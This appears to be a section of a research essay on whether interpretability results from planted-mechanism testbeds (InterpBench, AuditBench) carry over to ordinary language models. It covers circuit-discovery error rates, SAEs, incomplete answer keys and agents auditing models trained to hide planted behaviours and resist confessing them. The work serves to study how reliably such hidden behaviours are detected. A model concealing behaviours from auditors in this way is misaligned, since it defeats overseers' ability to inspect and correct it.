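A peculiarity of planted models could make a method's error rate on them a poor guide to its error rate on ordinary models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) may be an example. It did badly on InterpBench, perhaps because the gradients in those models are very small. The circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* allow a comparison with ordinary models. On two of the ten InterpBench tasks, EAP's circuits matched only 26% and 59% of the full model's answers on average, while those from EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) matched all of them. On the four tasks in ordinary models, EAP was never more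 than 8 percentage points behind EAP-IG. Judging EAP by the two bad InterpBench results alone would therefore have been too pessimistic for GPT-2. But four tasks are too few to rule out similar failures in ordinary models. If EAP failed this badly on a fifth of ordinary tasks, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing no such failure in four tasks.

The premise that ordinary models are at least as hard to interpret may not hold for SAEs. Pando's SAEs were made for the original Gemma, so they would fit that model better than the ones Pando's agents audited. In the automated search for a better agent, Claude Code discarded more than 45 attempts, some of which used SAE features, attention weights or hidden states, and found no fundamentally new source of information. Clumsy use of the tools is therefore a less likely explanation for the poor results, but poor fit is still a possible one. Gupta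 and colleagues didn't evaluate SAEs on InterpBench because its models have too few features. A tool designed to separate thousands of overlapping features might well fail when there are only a handful to find, and that would be weak evidence about its value for a large model.

A low benchmark score is much stronger evidence about ordinary models when researchers know why the method failed and can find the same cause in those models. For example, ACDC can miss one of two interchangeable heads, and Llama-3-8B's addition circuit has backup heads, so there is good reason to expect ACDC to make the same mistake there. Similarly, the theorem about flexible alignment maps covers networks of any size that meet its assumptions.

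### Does success carry over?

Success on a testbed is only weak evidence that a method will work on an ordinary model, because an ordinary model can contain difficulties that the testbed doesn't. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one way of planting behaviours can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

The same applies to a low false confirmation rate. Suppose that false hypotheses come in several types, that type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of them, and that the test accepts a share $r_k$ of that type. Then

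$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{false}) = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

For example, a test might accept 2% of hypotheses that include an irrelevant component and 40% of those that mistake a backup component for the main one (both numbers are invented). If the second type makes up 5% of the false hypotheses in a testbed and the first type makes up the rest, the test accepts 3.9% of false hypotheses overall. If each type makes up half in an ordinary model, it accepts 21%, even though the acceptance rate for each type is the same. In practice, those rates could also change.

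Three results from earlier sections give some evidence of whether performance carries over, though none is a clean comparison.

Faithfulness misranked discovered circuits about twice as often on ordinary models as on InterpBench under resampling (18.0% against 8.7%). But the comparison pits the ten largest suitable InterpBench circuits against only four circuits in ordinary models, and the candidate circuits also differed in quality. Rivals made by swapping parts of a circuit are somewhat more comparable, because the researchers followed the same recipe in both groups. According to the counts that Geng and colleagues report, these are the pooled misranking rates for such rivals:

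| Ablation | Ordinary models | InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Mean | 15.5% | 6.0% |
| Zero | 32.1% | 33.2% |

Results from InterpBench would have been too optimistic under mean ablation and about right under zero ablation, so no single factor can correct its error rates.

The ranking of agents also changed on an ordinary model. If each partly correct description earns half a point, as on the benchmark, Gemini's average fell from 0.59 on InterpBench's components to 0.20 on Llama-3-8B's addition circuit. Claude's rose from 0.58 to 0.90 and GPT-5.4's from 0.46 to 0.75, even though Llama-3-8B was supposedly the harder model.

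Differences in grading could explain part of this, since people rated the Llama descriptions and the stricter of two language models rated the others. The Llama test also covers only ten components, and their reference roles are less certain. Still, stricter grading can't easily explain why Gemini fell while the others rose. A more likely reason is that the benchmark has no decoys, so testing a component's causal effect does little to improve the score. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage from their agent, its description scores on the benchmark fell by at most 0.07.

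AuditBench compares planted models only with each other, but even among these the average success rate fell from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest. Some tools may have done worse on some groups partly because Sheshadri and colleagues refined them on 12 models that all had the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. The groups may also differ in how strongly they show the planted behaviour. Even so, if a change in training can cut the success rate by more than half, the rate on any one group is a poor estimate for a model that acquired its behaviour in some other way. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which of these groups is most like future models.

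### Is the answer key complete?

These error rates assume that the known mechanism is the only one the model uses. A trained model may also compute its answer in a second way that its makers did not check for. In InterpBench's original models, components outside the circuit might contribute to the output when several act together, or on inputs outside the task, which training did not cover.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the InterpBench models that were public in 2024 and concluded that some tasks didn't work as intended and that others were pure memorisation. If a model has memorised its answers, the planted program may describe its outputs but not how it produces them. They considered five tasks the most robust: computing the fraction of "x" tokens, comparing the shares of opening and closing tokens, classifying tokens by frequency, removing consecutive duplicates, and extracting unique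 tokens. Yet in four of these five, mean-ablating everything outside the planted circuit reduces the model's accuracy to below 90%, which means the circuit is incomplete.

An incomplete answer key can bias a false confirmation rate in either direction. If a hypothesis includes a real second route, the key will label it false, and a test that correctly accepts it will seem to have made a mistake. Let $q$ be the share of hypotheses labelled false that are really true. With $\alpha$ for the true false confirmation rate and $1-\beta$ for the share of true hypotheses that the test accepts, the measured rate is

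$$(1-q)\,\alpha + q\,(1-\beta)$$

If a test accepts 5% of false hypotheses and 90% of true ones, and 5% of the hypotheses labelled false are actually true, the measured false-confirmation rate rises from 5% to 9.25%. The opposite error occurs when a hypothesis claims that the planted circuit is the whole mechanism. The answer key lists that hypothesis as true, so accepting it counts as correct even though the claim may be false.

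These labels matter more the better a test is, because most of a good test's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. Anders and Garriga-Alonso call this a chicken-and-egg problem. If an SAE doesn't find the expected features in one of their models, either the SAE or the model's training has failed. One partial check is to run the same method on the compiled version of the task, where anyone can read the mechanism from the weights. If the method fails there too, incomplete training can't be the reason. If it fails only on the trained version, the model may have learned a second way to do the task, or its messier weights may have been too hard for the method.
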